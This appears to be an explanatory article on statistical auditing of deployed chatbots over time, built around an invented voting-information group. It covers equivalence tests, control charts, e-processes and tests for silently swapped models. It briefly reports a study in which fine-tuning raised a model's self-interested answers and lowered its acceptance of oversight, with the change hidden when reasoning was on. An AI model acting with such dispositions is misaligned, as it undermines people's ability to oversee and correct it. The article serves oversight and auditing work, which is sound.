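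The voting group can run the same check on answers it already has by comparing the first and second answers to each question. The difference between the two failure rates should have a standard error of about 1.9 points. Over half a year, four chatbots would produce 104 of these differences, and about five should exceed 3.7 points in either direction. If many more do, the two sets of answers differ in some way that the group hasn't accounted for.

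This check can miss variation between dates. In Kaplan's study, results for an unmodified model differed by up to 3 points between server instances (separate rented copies of the machine and software), and in one case the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. If similar variation added an error with a standard deviation of 1 point to the voting group's result on each date, the group's minimum detectable change would rise from 3.8 to 5.5 points.

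### Changes that a summary score hid

Before the main experiments, Kaplan ran a broader test of seven traits on Qwen. After Qwen was trained on only harmful medical advice, its overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was not a clear change because the interval ran from an 8.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise. But self-interested answers became about 18 points more common, and acceptance of oversight fell by about 16 points, although the fall in acceptance was borderline.

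Selecting the largest of seven changes tends to overstate its size, so Kaplan wrote new stems for those two traits and retested them. The change in self-interest was still clear, at 12 points (interval 8 to 17).

The voting group's average can hide a change in the same way. Suppose the failure rate on polling places, the topic of 40 of the 200 questions, rises from 20% to 30%. The overall rate rises by only 2 points, and the group would detect this about three times in ten. Testing polling places separately would detect the change nearly half the time, even with a stricter threshold to allow for testing three topics. In simulations by Kübler and colleagues, pooling all the questions worked best when every task got worse, and testing the largest drop worked best when only one task did.

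Reasoning hid even more. This table gives the change in Qwen's rate of desired answers on self-interest, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

After training in which three quarters of the answers were harmful, the model seemed unaffected when it could reason first, but was 30 points worse with reasoning switched off. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning, or a few sentences, were enough to reduce the change from 21 points to 5.

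A chat product may let users choose how long the model reasons, or the vendor may change the default, as Anthropic did when it lowered Claude Code's. The group should record the setting and test both short and long reasoning where the product offers them. Otherwise, a shorter default could expose a regression that happened months earlier, and the group would date it wrongly.

Kaplan didn't test closed models or any vendor's real updates, so the detectable changes of 2.5 to 10.8 points don't apply to voting questions. Any auditor can still use the same checks.

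### Why "no significant change" does not mean "no change"

Suppose the group measures a rise of 1 point with a standard error of 1.3. The 95% interval runs from −1.6 to 3.6 points, so the change isn't significant, but a real rise of 3 points would also fit the data. As *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, nothing is detectable if the test is small enough. A vendor could get "no significant change" just by asking very few questions.

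To show that a chatbot stayed about the same, the group needs an equivalence test. It first sets a tolerance, which is the largest change it considers unimportant. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a rise at least that large and the other to rule out a fall at least that large. If each uses a 5% error rate, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the tolerance. Here are four possible results with a tolerance of 4 points either way:

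| Measured change | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 points | −2.1 to 3.1 | −1.7 to 2.7 | Equivalent within 4 points |
| +2.5 points | −0.1 to 5.1 | 0.3 to 4.7 | Unclear |
| +6 points | 3.4 to 8.6 | 3.8 to 8.2 | Worse |
| +2 points, with 800 questions | 0.7 to 3.3 | 0.9 to 3.1 | Worse, but within the tolerance |

The results in the last row can both be true because a large panel can show both that a chatbot got worse and that the change was smaller than the group cares about. To show just that the chatbot didn't get much worse, the group needs only the upper limit.

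A narrower tolerance requires a larger panel of questions. If nothing has changed, the group could establish equivalence within 4 points about 82% of the time with its 200 questions, but within 3 points only about 45% of the time. Raising that 45% to 80% would take about 340 questions.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) bases the tolerance on the smallest effect of interest. For the voting group, this means judging how many misled voters matter before it sees the results, because afterwards it could always find a tolerance just wide enough for the test to succeed. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) set a limit of 0.3 points on a seven-point quality scale before testing compressed models. A model stored at 4-bit precision stayed within the limit, but 3-bit versions didn't. *Response drift across frontier large language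 models* (2026) uses a tolerance of 5 percentage points and repeats the test at 3 and 7, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

The bounds in the later study of dispositions are weaker evidence, because Kaplan calculated them after the experiments. With reasoning on, training on 75% harmful answers changed the result by at most 2.9 points in either direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such results "exclusion bounds", because they rule out larger changes but don't show that smaller ones are unimportant. The 2.9-point bound also doesn't cover variation between servers or the model's behavior with reasoning off.

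### Has the meaning of the answers shifted?

All these tests need a verdict on each answer. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, instead test whether answers to a prompt have shifted in meaning, which requires no answer key. They designed the test for changes to a prompt or a model, and an auditor could use it to compare two dates:

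1. Collect the same number of answers to one prompt on each date.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Calculate how similar the old answers are to one another, and how similar they are to the new ones.
3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are.
4. Shuffle the dates among the answers many times and repeat the calculation. The p-value is approximately the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one.

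In one example, telling GPT-4 to act as a comedian significantly shifted its answers to a health question, while telling it to act as a doctor did not.

A shift in meaning is different from a rise in the failure rate. If a chatbot adds a paragraph of caveats to every answer, this test may signal a change although the facts are the same. If it changes a deadline from October 5 to October 6, the two answers have nearly the same numerical representation, and the test may miss an error that could keep someone from voting. A non-significant result means only that the chosen measure of similarity detected no shift. When Rauba and colleagues compared eight models with GPT-4, only two differed significantly. GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, was not one of them, which suggests that the test had little power at that sample size.

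The voting group's weekly panel has too few repeats for this test. With two answers per date, there are only six ways to divide the four answers between the dates, so the p-value for one question can't fall below about 0.17. To test all 200 questions separately while keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, the group would need p-values below 0.00025, which requires at least eight answers per question on each date. The test would be more useful for a few important questions that have no agreed answer key, such as how a chatbot describes a disputed election. People could then read the answers that shifted and decide whether they got worse.

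## Watching continuously without raising false alarms

Each test in a weekly audit is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose the voting group tests every week, at the 5% level, whether one chatbot's failure rate still equals its long-run 10%, and the chatbot never changes. (The group's figures are invented, as before.) The chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after 14 weeks, 74% after half a year and 93% after a year.

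*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value is certain to get a significant result eventually, even if nothing has changed. Li repeated a z-test after every score, and it raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams of assistant answers and 67% of the unchanged streams of summaries. When Li did introduce a change, 16 of the 60 alarms on assistant answers came before the change.

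Two families of methods deal with this. Control charts make false alarms rare on average, while e-processes limit the chance of ever raising one.

### Limits from the panel's own variation

The physicist Walter Shewhart invented the control chart in the 1920s to monitor factory production. The auditor plots each week's failure rate and signals when it leaves the range

long-run rate ± 3 × standard deviation of the weekly rates

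If the weekly rates follow a normal distribution and nothing has changed, each week's rate has a 0.27% chance of falling outside these limits. The average number of audit dates before a rule raises an alarm, called the average run length, is one divided by that probability. For an unchanged chatbot, it is 370 weeks, or about seven years.

The group has to use the right standard deviation. If it treats its 400 answers as independent draws, it gets 1.5 percentage points and an upper limit of 14.5%. But with a fixed panel, only the chance variation in repeated answers moves the rate, and this has a standard deviation of 0.95 points. The correct upper limit is about 12.8%. The table gives the average number of weeks before the rate crosses each upper limit:

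| True failure rate | Limit of 14.5% | Limit of 12.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (false alarm) | about a million | 741 |
| 11% | about 9,000 | 39 |
| 12% | about 240 | 5 |
| 14% | 3 | 1 |

With the wrong limit, the group would probably miss a rise to 12% for the whole life of the audit.

These figures hold if the group knows the long-run rate exactly, all 200 questions stay fixed, chance errors in different weeks are independent and normally distributed, and their standard deviation stays at 0.95 points. If the standard deviation grew with the failure rate, detecting a rise to 12% would take about 130 weeks under the wrong limit and still about 5 under the right one. If the group kept only 100 questions fixed and charted only those, the standard deviation would be 1.3 points and the upper limit 14.0%.

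### Adding up small rises

A Shewhart chart judges each week on its own, so it takes 39 weeks on average to notice a rise to 11%. Two other charts accumulate evidence from earlier weeks. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, first converts each weekly rate into a standardized deviation z, the distance from the long-run rate in standard deviations. It then keeps a running total:

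new total = max(0, old total + z − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from building up in the running total. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) set k to half the smallest shift the auditor wants to detect quickly, and choose the alarm threshold to give the desired average run length between false alarms. An allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 5 are common choices. A second running total, with the sign of z reversed, detects falls.

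The exponentially weighted chart averages all the weeks so far and gives recent ones more weight:

new average = w × this week's rate + (1 − w) × old average

With w = 0.2, last week counts 80% as much as this week, the week before that 64%, and so on. The limits in week t are

long-run rate ± L × standard deviation × √(w/(2 − w) × [1 − (1 − w)²ᵗ])

With L = 2.938, the upper limit for the voting group settles at about 10.9%. Here is an invented run in which the chatbot gets worse after the third week:

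| Week | True rate | Measured rate | Cumulative sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.5% | 0.03 | 10.10% |
| 2 | 10% | 9.25% | 0 | 9.93% |
| 3 | 10% | 10.0% | 0 | 9.94% |
| 4 | 12% | 12.25% | 1.87 | 10.41% |
| 5 | 12% | 11.5% | 2.95 | 10.62% |
| 6 | 12% | 12.5% | 5.09 | 11.00% |

Both charts signaled in week 6, although no single week crossed the Shewhart limit of 12.8%. The cumulative sum was last at zero in week 3, which suggests the change came in week 4. The average of the weeks since then, 12.1%, is a first estimate of the new failure rate, but it tends to be too high because the group stopped when the results looked bad.

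*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives average run lengths for charts that look for shifts in both directions. In the voting group's units, they are:

| True failure rate | Shewhart | Cumulative sum | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (false alarm) | 370 weeks | 465 | 465 |
| 10.5% | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 10.9% | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 11.9% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 12.8% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

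The cumulative sum takes about 10 weeks to detect a rise to 11%, compared with 39 for the Shewhart chart, and raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is faster only for large jumps. The group could run both, since a bad system prompt can cause a sudden jump, while a gradual decline in search quality would cause a slow rise. However, running both would raise more false alarms than running either alone.

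### When one bad week affects every question

All these run lengths assume that the weekly rate varies only because of chance in individual answers. But some things affect many answers in the same week. A wrong page may reach the top of the search results, or the vendor's servers may be overloaded. Kaplan found that even the choice of server can affect an unmodified model's answers.

Suppose such shocks add an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 point each week. The combined standard deviation is √(0.95² + 1²), or about 1.4 points. If the group kept its limits at three times 0.95, an unchanged chatbot would set off a false alarm every 26 weeks on average instead of every 370. More questions or repeats wouldn't help, because they reduce only the 0.95-point part of the error.

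To estimate the size of the shocks, the group needs a baseline period of many weeks, such as 20 in which nothing appears to have changed. If the 20 weekly rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, subtracting the variance expected from chance in the answers (0.9) from the observed variance (1.9) leaves 1.0, the variance of the shocks. The group should use the 1.4-point standard deviation to set the upper limit, which raises it to 14.1%. A rise to 12% would then take about 16 weeks to signal instead of 5. An estimate from 20 weeks is still rough, since the standard deviation will typically be off by about 16%.

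Franck and colleagues note that research on detecting drift in machine learning contains little or no discussion of how much a process normally varies, and that it usually compares new results with the average of all results so far, including the latest. The voting group should instead estimate the baseline once and then freeze it. If the chatbot got slightly worse every week, a running average would worsen too and hide part of the decline.

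Shocks can also last for weeks. A misleading web page may stay at the top of the search results for a month, and a cumulative sum will add up the four bad weeks and signal. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that auditors should treat a deployed model's outputs as a dependent sequence and set the alarm threshold from how that sequence behaves in a reference period. The reference period must be long enough to contain several such shocks, and few audits will have one that long. An easier check is to look at the other three chatbots. If all four get worse in the same week, the group should suspect its own software, judge or answer key before it suspects the four vendors.

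### Betting that something has changed

An e-process works like the imaginary gambler in the test for new kinds of failure. Here the gambler starts with $1 and bets every week that the failure rate has risen, at odds that mean breaking even on average if nothing has changed. One suitable rule is to multiply the gambler's money each week by

exp(z − 1/2)

This is the probability of the week's result if the rate had risen by one standard deviation, to about 10.9%, divided by its probability if the rate were still 10%. The same six weeks give:

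| Week | Measured rate | Multiplier | Gambler's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5% | 1.03 | $1.03 |
| 2 | 9.25% | 0.28 | $0.28 |
| 3 | 10.0% | 0.61 | $0.17 |
| 4 | 12.25% | 6.50 | $1.11 |
| 5 | 11.5% | 2.95 | $3.28 |
| 6 | 12.5% | 8.46 | $27.77 |

The group raises the alarm when the gambler has at least $20, which happens in week 6. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of a false alarm under such a rule is at most one in twenty. Because every bet is fair, the gambler's expected money is at most $1, even if the gambler stops on reaching $20. If the chance of reaching $20 were more than one in twenty, the expected money would be more than $1. In general, if the group raises the alarm at 1/α dollars, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, however long the group watches and however often it looks. A control chart, in contrast, is certain to raise a false alarm eventually.

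The guarantee depends on the bets being fair, and the shared shocks described above would make them unfair. If the true standard deviation were 1.4 points and the group used 0.95, the gambler would gain an average of 74% per week even with an unchanged chatbot.

Li's monitor uses a safer kind of bet. Adapted to the weekly failure rate, the multiplier is

1 + λ × (measured rate − 10%)

This bet is fair whatever the size of the shocks, as long as the expected rate each week, given the earlier weeks, is 10%. The gambler may choose a new λ every week from past results, but λ can't exceed 10, because a larger λ would put the gambler in debt after a week with no failures. This bet is slower than the first rule. If the rate rose to 12% at the start of the audit, it would take about 17 weeks to reach $20, while the first rule would take two or three.

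### Are e-processes slower than charts?

They can be much slower if the change comes late. The first rule takes six or seven weeks to signal a rise to 11% at the start of the audit. But the gambler steadily loses money while the chatbot stays the same, and after half a year without change, the gambler typically has about two millionths of a dollar left. The rule would then take about 30 weeks to signal the same rise.

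The cumulative-sum chart tracks the money of a gambler who makes the same bets but gets topped up to $1 whenever a loss leaves less. Its running total is the natural logarithm of that money, so its threshold of 5 corresponds to $148. The top-ups keep the chart ready for a late change, but they also mean that it has no lifetime limit on false alarms.

The group can get most of both advantages by splitting the dollar into 52 equal shares and starting a new gambler with one share each week for a year. Detecting a rise to 11% then takes roughly 11 weeks, whenever the rise comes, and the chance of a false alarm during the year is at most 5%. A cumulative-sum chart designed to detect only rises takes about 10 weeks and has about the same chance of a false alarm in a year, if its assumptions hold.

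Li's experiments make e-processes look better than this. They compared Li's e-process with a Page–Hinkley detector, which Franck and colleagues show is mathematically equivalent to a cumulative-sum chart. Li set the detector's threshold using 60 streams with no drift. Both methods monitored the same scores from a judge that changed partway through, and these are the results on assistant answers:

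| Change in the judge | E-process | Calibrated Page–Hinkley |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | 97% detected, median delay 498 items | 8%, 555 items |
| Stricter scoring prompt | 97%, 370 items | 65%, 530 items |
| Artificial shift | 97%, 120 items | 100%, 295 items |

Both methods kept false alarms below 10%. The e-process had a smaller lead on summaries. Part of its lead may come from the setup. The change came after only about 60 scores, so the e-process had lost little of its betting money by then. It also adjusted its bets to the data, whereas a cumulative-sum chart works best for the size of shift it was designed for.

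A cumulative-sum chart suits the voting group's decisions about when to investigate, because a false alarm there wastes only some staff time. An e-process is better for deciding what to publish, because it lets the group state a limit on the chance that the audit will, at any point, report a change in a chatbot that hasn't changed.

### Letting a program choose the bets

So far, the gambler has bet only that the average failure rate has risen. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025), a small neural network places the bets instead. The auditor sends each prompt to the original model and to the current one, and a scoring program rates every answer from 0 to 1. The network is trained on all earlier scores to find any pattern that separates the two models. It then bets that the pattern will appear in the next batch. The bets stay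 fair because the network never bets on scores it has already seen.

The researchers further trained three small open models to undo their safety training, saving ten altered versions of each along the way. The scores measured how toxic the answers were. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts, and needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the test raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs.

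The test also has a tolerance setting, which shrinks the winnings slightly at every step so that small differences don't add up to an alarm. In a translation example, the researchers set the tolerance to the difference that adding a few worked examples to the prompt would make. The test then distinguished Llama 3 from a much better translation model in nearly every run after only 100 prompts.

An outside auditor could use saved answers in place of the original model. The voting group would need ten weeks to ask 2,000 prompts with its weekly panel of 200, but the test needs a stream of prompts, and repeating the same 200 would not provide independent evidence about new ones. The test signals any shift in the scores, including an improvement. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't designed to detect highly isolated changes, such as a hidden trigger phrase, and that it depends on a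 usable scoring program.

Zhou, Vossler and colleagues let the auditor choose the questions as well as the bets. Suppose the voting group demands a failure rate of at most 10% on every sizable topic and suspects that the chatbot fails more often on questions about Georgia. The group could bet that the chatbot fails 40% of them. Each failure then multiplies the group's money by 4 (40% divided by 10%), and each correct answer multiplies it by two thirds (60% divided by 90%). Three failures and two correct answers would turn $1 into about $28, enough for an alarm. The group may switch to another suspected topic at any point and carry its money over, because no sequence of bets would be favorable if the chatbot met the standard on every topic. In the researchers' own tests, 20 observations were sometimes enough to raise an alarm.

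Such a search can't estimate the average failure rate, because the auditor picks hard questions. If the search finds nothing, the chatbot has passed only that auditor's search. The researchers prove that a pass shows more general reliability only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find any weak topic that exists.

### What AI Watchman found among 421 topics

The voting group has four chatbots to watch, while AI Watchman, the project that Metaxa and Engler described in their case for continuous monitoring, has hundreds of series. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center and 20 from research on Chinese censorship, grouped them into 52 categories and matched each topic with about ten Wikipedia pages, 3,121 in all. Every two weeks, the system asked GPT-4.1,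 GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page and recorded which pages they refused. Every week, it also sent the pages to OpenAI's separate moderation filter.

Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but Metaxa and Engler cited much larger jumps on two topics. GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between August 18 and September 1, 2025, and GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20% in early September.

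With about ten pages per topic, those jumps are roughly four pages and two pages. Testing every topic at the 5% level would have produced about 21 signals per round for each model by chance alone, and testing the 52 categories would have produced about 2.6. The project didn't run such tests, so a more useful question is how often chance would produce jumps of this size.

GPT-4.1 refused 173 pages in some rounds and repeated them in others, and GPT-5 did the same with 62. If these pages were spread evenly over the topics and each were refused at random half the time, the refusal rate would rise by 20 points or more on about three topics per round for GPT-4.1, and on about one topic every two rounds for GPT-5. A rise of 40 points would almost never happen. Chance would therefore produce a jump like GPT-5's on abortion fairly often, but the Israel jump is much harder to explain by chance. This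 calculation is rough because similar pages may be refused together, which would make large jumps more common.

AI Watchman asked about each page only once per round, but the researchers followed up when GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion also rose to 30%. They sent four of the pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
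| Abortion | Newly refused | 88 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused before | 75 |
| Skilled worker (control) | Not refused | 0 |

The third page shows the weakness of single queries, since a page that the model refuses three times in four still passes one check in four. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase, which is reasonable because pages with refusal rates this high would have been unlikely to pass earlier rounds. But the repeats measure only the rate after the jump, and the case would be stronger with 100 repeats from before it.

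One round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, and the researchers estimate that repeating every query often enough to get error bounds could multiply that cost a hundredfold. Repeating only the queries about pages that spike is much cheaper. Asking about ten such pages 20 times each adds 200 queries to a round of 3,121. Every round should also include repeats for a few randomly chosen pages, so that there is a baseline when one of them spikes.

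### Splitting by topic without drowning in alarms

An average can hide a decline on one topic in continuous monitoring too. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) warns of the same problem in medical AI. Li tested it with chatbot answers by lowering quality on only one topic and one rating scale. A monitor that pooled the topics never detected the decline. Another monitor, which tracked a separate series for each combination of six topics and five scales, did detect it, although having 30 series raised its alarm threshold to $300.

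That threshold comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of series. The voting group has 12 series, three topics for each of four chatbots. With ordinary three-standard-deviation limits, the group would produce a false alarm about every 31 weeks on average. Widening the limits to 3.7 standard deviations restores the group's average to one false alarm every 370 weeks.

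Even with the wider limits, the separate chart for polling places signals sooner than a chart of the overall rate. If failures on polling places rise from 20% to 30%, as in the earlier example, the separate chart signals in about 2 weeks, while a Shewhart chart of the overall rate takes about 5 weeks.

With 421 topics, the Bonferroni correction becomes severe. An e-process would have to reach $8,420 on a topic before the auditor could report it. Dolin and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false signals among all the signals raised. One such method, known as e-BH, ranks the series by the gambler's money. It reports the top k series, for the largest k at which each of them has at least

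number of series / (k × α)

With 421 topics and α at 5%, a single topic needs $8,420 to be reported, but if ten topics have moved, each needs only $842. The method remains valid when topics rise and fall together, as they may when a shared shock hits many at once. On average, at most one in twenty reported topics would be a false discovery.

This suits a long list of leads for journalists to investigate. If the group accuses one vendor of one regression, the stricter Bonferroni correction is the better choice, because readers will care about the chance that this accusation is false.

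### Resetting the baseline

When a vendor announces a new model, the old baseline no longer describes the product. The group should compare the weeks before and after the announcement, publish the difference, and then start a new baseline. Xie similarly says that statistical guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt once a system has entered a new regime.

AI Watchman had this problem in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out and the project's emulation of ChatGPT switched from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. Refusals fell sharply, as OpenAI had said they would. But GPT-5 words its refusals differently, so the researchers had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases to detect them. GPT-5 also often summarizes a page or leaves out parts of it instead of refusing, and the refusal rate doesn't count this, so part of the fall may be a change in style. A change in the auditor's own method, such as a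 new phrase list or new questions, needs a reset for the same reason.

A new baseline that is too short causes false alarms. After four weeks, the new average has a standard error of half the weekly standard deviation. About one time in six, the average will be too low by at least that much, and a cumulative-sum chart will then falsely signal a rise after an average of 38 weeks or fewer. If the questions and repeats are the same as before, the group can start from its old estimate of the weekly standard deviation and use the new weeks to estimate the average.

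The textbook chapter describes restarting the cumulative sum at half its threshold instead of zero, which detects a failed repair sooner. The average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift falls from 10.4 weeks to 6.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 weeks to 430. This would be useful when a vendor announces a fix after a regression, provided that the group measures against the baseline from before the regression.

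Resets also let vendors avoid detection when a chatbot gets worse in small steps. If each of six announced updates raised the failure rate by 1 percentage point, and the group reset its baseline every time, the rate could rise from 10% to 16% without any chart signaling. The group should therefore keep a second chart that compares each week's failure rate with the original baseline, using only questions whose wording and scoring rule haven't changed.

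Each restart of an e-process also adds another chance of a false alarm. Five runs with a 5% limit each have up to a 25% chance of at least one false alarm. If the group wants a 5% limit for the whole audit and expects four updates, it can allow 1% for each of the five runs, which raises the alarm threshold from $20 to $100.

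## Detecting that the model behind a name has changed

The voting group can't tell from a rise in the failure rate whether the company has replaced the model, because new hidden instructions or search results can also raise the rate. A company can also replace a model without changing how often it fails. The group therefore needs one test for whether the model has changed and another for whether it has gotten worse.

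*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared different providers' versions of the same open models. The difference in how two versions wrote accounted for only 39% of the variation in the gap between their scores on programming problems. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme case among services that resell access to well-known models. Three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash passed an identity check but got only about 37% of medical exam questions right, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers had cut back the model's reasoning.

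### A cheap test that triggers an expensive one

An identity test is cheap because it needs no answer key or judge. Any difference counts, so the auditor can use whatever prompt reveals one fastest, even a single letter, and read only the first token of the reply. The voting group, by contrast, needs realistic questions, complete answers and a verdict on each to measure a failure rate. At the invented price of $0.50 per answer, its 400 weekly answers cost $200 per chatbot. Some identity tests cost less than a dollar a year, even with hourly requests.

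This makes a two-stage audit possible. The identity test runs every hour. If it signals a change and keeps doing so for a day, the group asks its 200 questions eight times each and compares the results with eight earlier answers to each question. For $800, the group can then detect a change of 1.9 percentage points, half the smallest change its weekly panel can detect. It has to collect the earlier answers in advance, because the old model may be gone by the time the test signals a change, and it needs a new set after every confirmed change.

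The alarm also shows roughly when the change happened, so the group knows which answers to compare. Because it comes from unrelated prompts, the alarm is no more likely to go off in weeks when the failure count was high by chance. A single comparison at that point therefore keeps its 5% false-alarm rate.

The hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so it needs its own protection against false alarms. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accumulates evidence over successive checks, as an e-process does. The system sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the first tokens of the replies with a stored baseline. In controlled trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, different server software and reduced numerical precision at the next check. A small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to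 0.6, took 18 checks to detect.

### Comparing samples of text

Gao and colleagues' method, model equality testing, needs only text. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a reference, which can be a trusted copy of the model or the same endpoint at an earlier date. For every two answers to a prompt, the test measures the share of positions at which they have the same character. It averages these shares within the reference answers (A), within the endpoint's answers (B) and between the two groups (C):

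distance = A + B − 2C

If the same model wrote both groups, answers match across the groups about as often as within them, and the distance is close to zero. If answers match 30% of the time within the reference, 34% within the endpoint's answers and 25% between the groups, the distance is 0.14. A permutation test shuffles the answers between the groups to check whether chance could explain a distance that large.

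The test had a median power of 77.4% to detect when the researchers had compressed or watermarked five open models, using ten answers to each of 25 prompts. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. In a harder setting, the test always detected replacement by an unrelated model, but it distinguished between some members of the Llama family only about 75% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the versions Meta had published, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

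Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on six endpoints whose true models they knew, it missed 18.7% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.7% of endpoints that served the advertised model.

### Ranking answers against a trusted copy

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, need only one answer per prompt from the endpoint. In return, the auditor has to run a trusted copy of the model, so the method works only for open models:

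1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint, once each.
2. Have the trusted copy answer each prompt 100 times.
3. Score every answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens its words tend to be.
4. Find where the endpoint's answer ranks among the 100 local ones.

If the endpoint runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any rank, so the ranks should spread evenly. A different model's answers may cluster at one end. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard way of comparing distributions, measures how far the ranks are from an even spread.

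The prompts come from real conversations, which makes the audit hard for a provider to recognize. But the test often misses subtle changes. Its average power, taken over every share of substituted requests from none to all, was 64% for a version of Llama 3.2 3B stored at 4-bit precision. For 8-bit versions of Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, it was about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

The rank test ignores some trivial differences that distort a character-by-character comparison. Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each answer, and model equality testing flagged the endpoint in every trial. The rate fell to 21% after Zhu and colleagues restored the space.

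### One token and its probabilities

Some endpoints return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, along with the token that the software drew. These log-probabilities contain far more information than the token alone. Chauvin and colleagues use them in a method called log-probability tracking. The auditor repeatedly sends the letter "x", asks for one token and averages each candidate token's log-probability over the requests. With aᵢ for token i's average in the first period, bᵢ for its average in the second and n for the number of tokens seen, the statistic is

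S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

If the log-probabilities of three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.6, −1.1 and −3.4 in the second, the absolute differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and their mean, S, is 0.2. Even an unchanged model's log-probabilities vary between requests, so the auditor again uses a permutation test, this time shuffling the requests between the two periods.

The researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models and compared three ways of telling them from the originals. The score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more different than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guessing:

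| Method | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944), but the difference in cost is very large. The prices cover one answer to each prompt every hour, at OpenAI's rates for GPT-4.1. A test combines many of these hourly rounds, so detecting a change may take hours.

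The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for over four months and compared each day's hourly results with those of the day before. They flagged a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This produced 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, and 34 of these changes affected open models. The true number of changes is unknown. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier signals, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

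The biggest obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them. Providers can also make the test more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI ruled out one-token requests to GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter by requiring at least 16 output tokens.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

In a later paper, Chauvin and colleagues detect changes without log-probabilities. Their method, B3IT, uses prompts for which two next tokens are almost tied for the top score. Suppose the scores differ by 0.01, and a tiny update widens the gap to 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises only from 50.2% to 51.2% (ignoring all other tokens). At a temperature of 0.01, it rises from 73% to 99%. For most prompts, one token is so far ahead that a tiny update has no visible effect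 at low temperature.

An auditor can find these prompts, called border inputs, without any knowledge of the model. The auditor sends very short random prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If two tokens are equally likely, three tries will produce both 75% of the time. The auditor then stores 50 answers to each of five border inputs. For every later check, the auditor sends each of the five three times, which takes 15 short requests. If answers that used to alternate between two tokens settle on one, the model or the way it runs has probably changed.

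On altered open models, B3IT scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. A temperature-zero version of model equality testing scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

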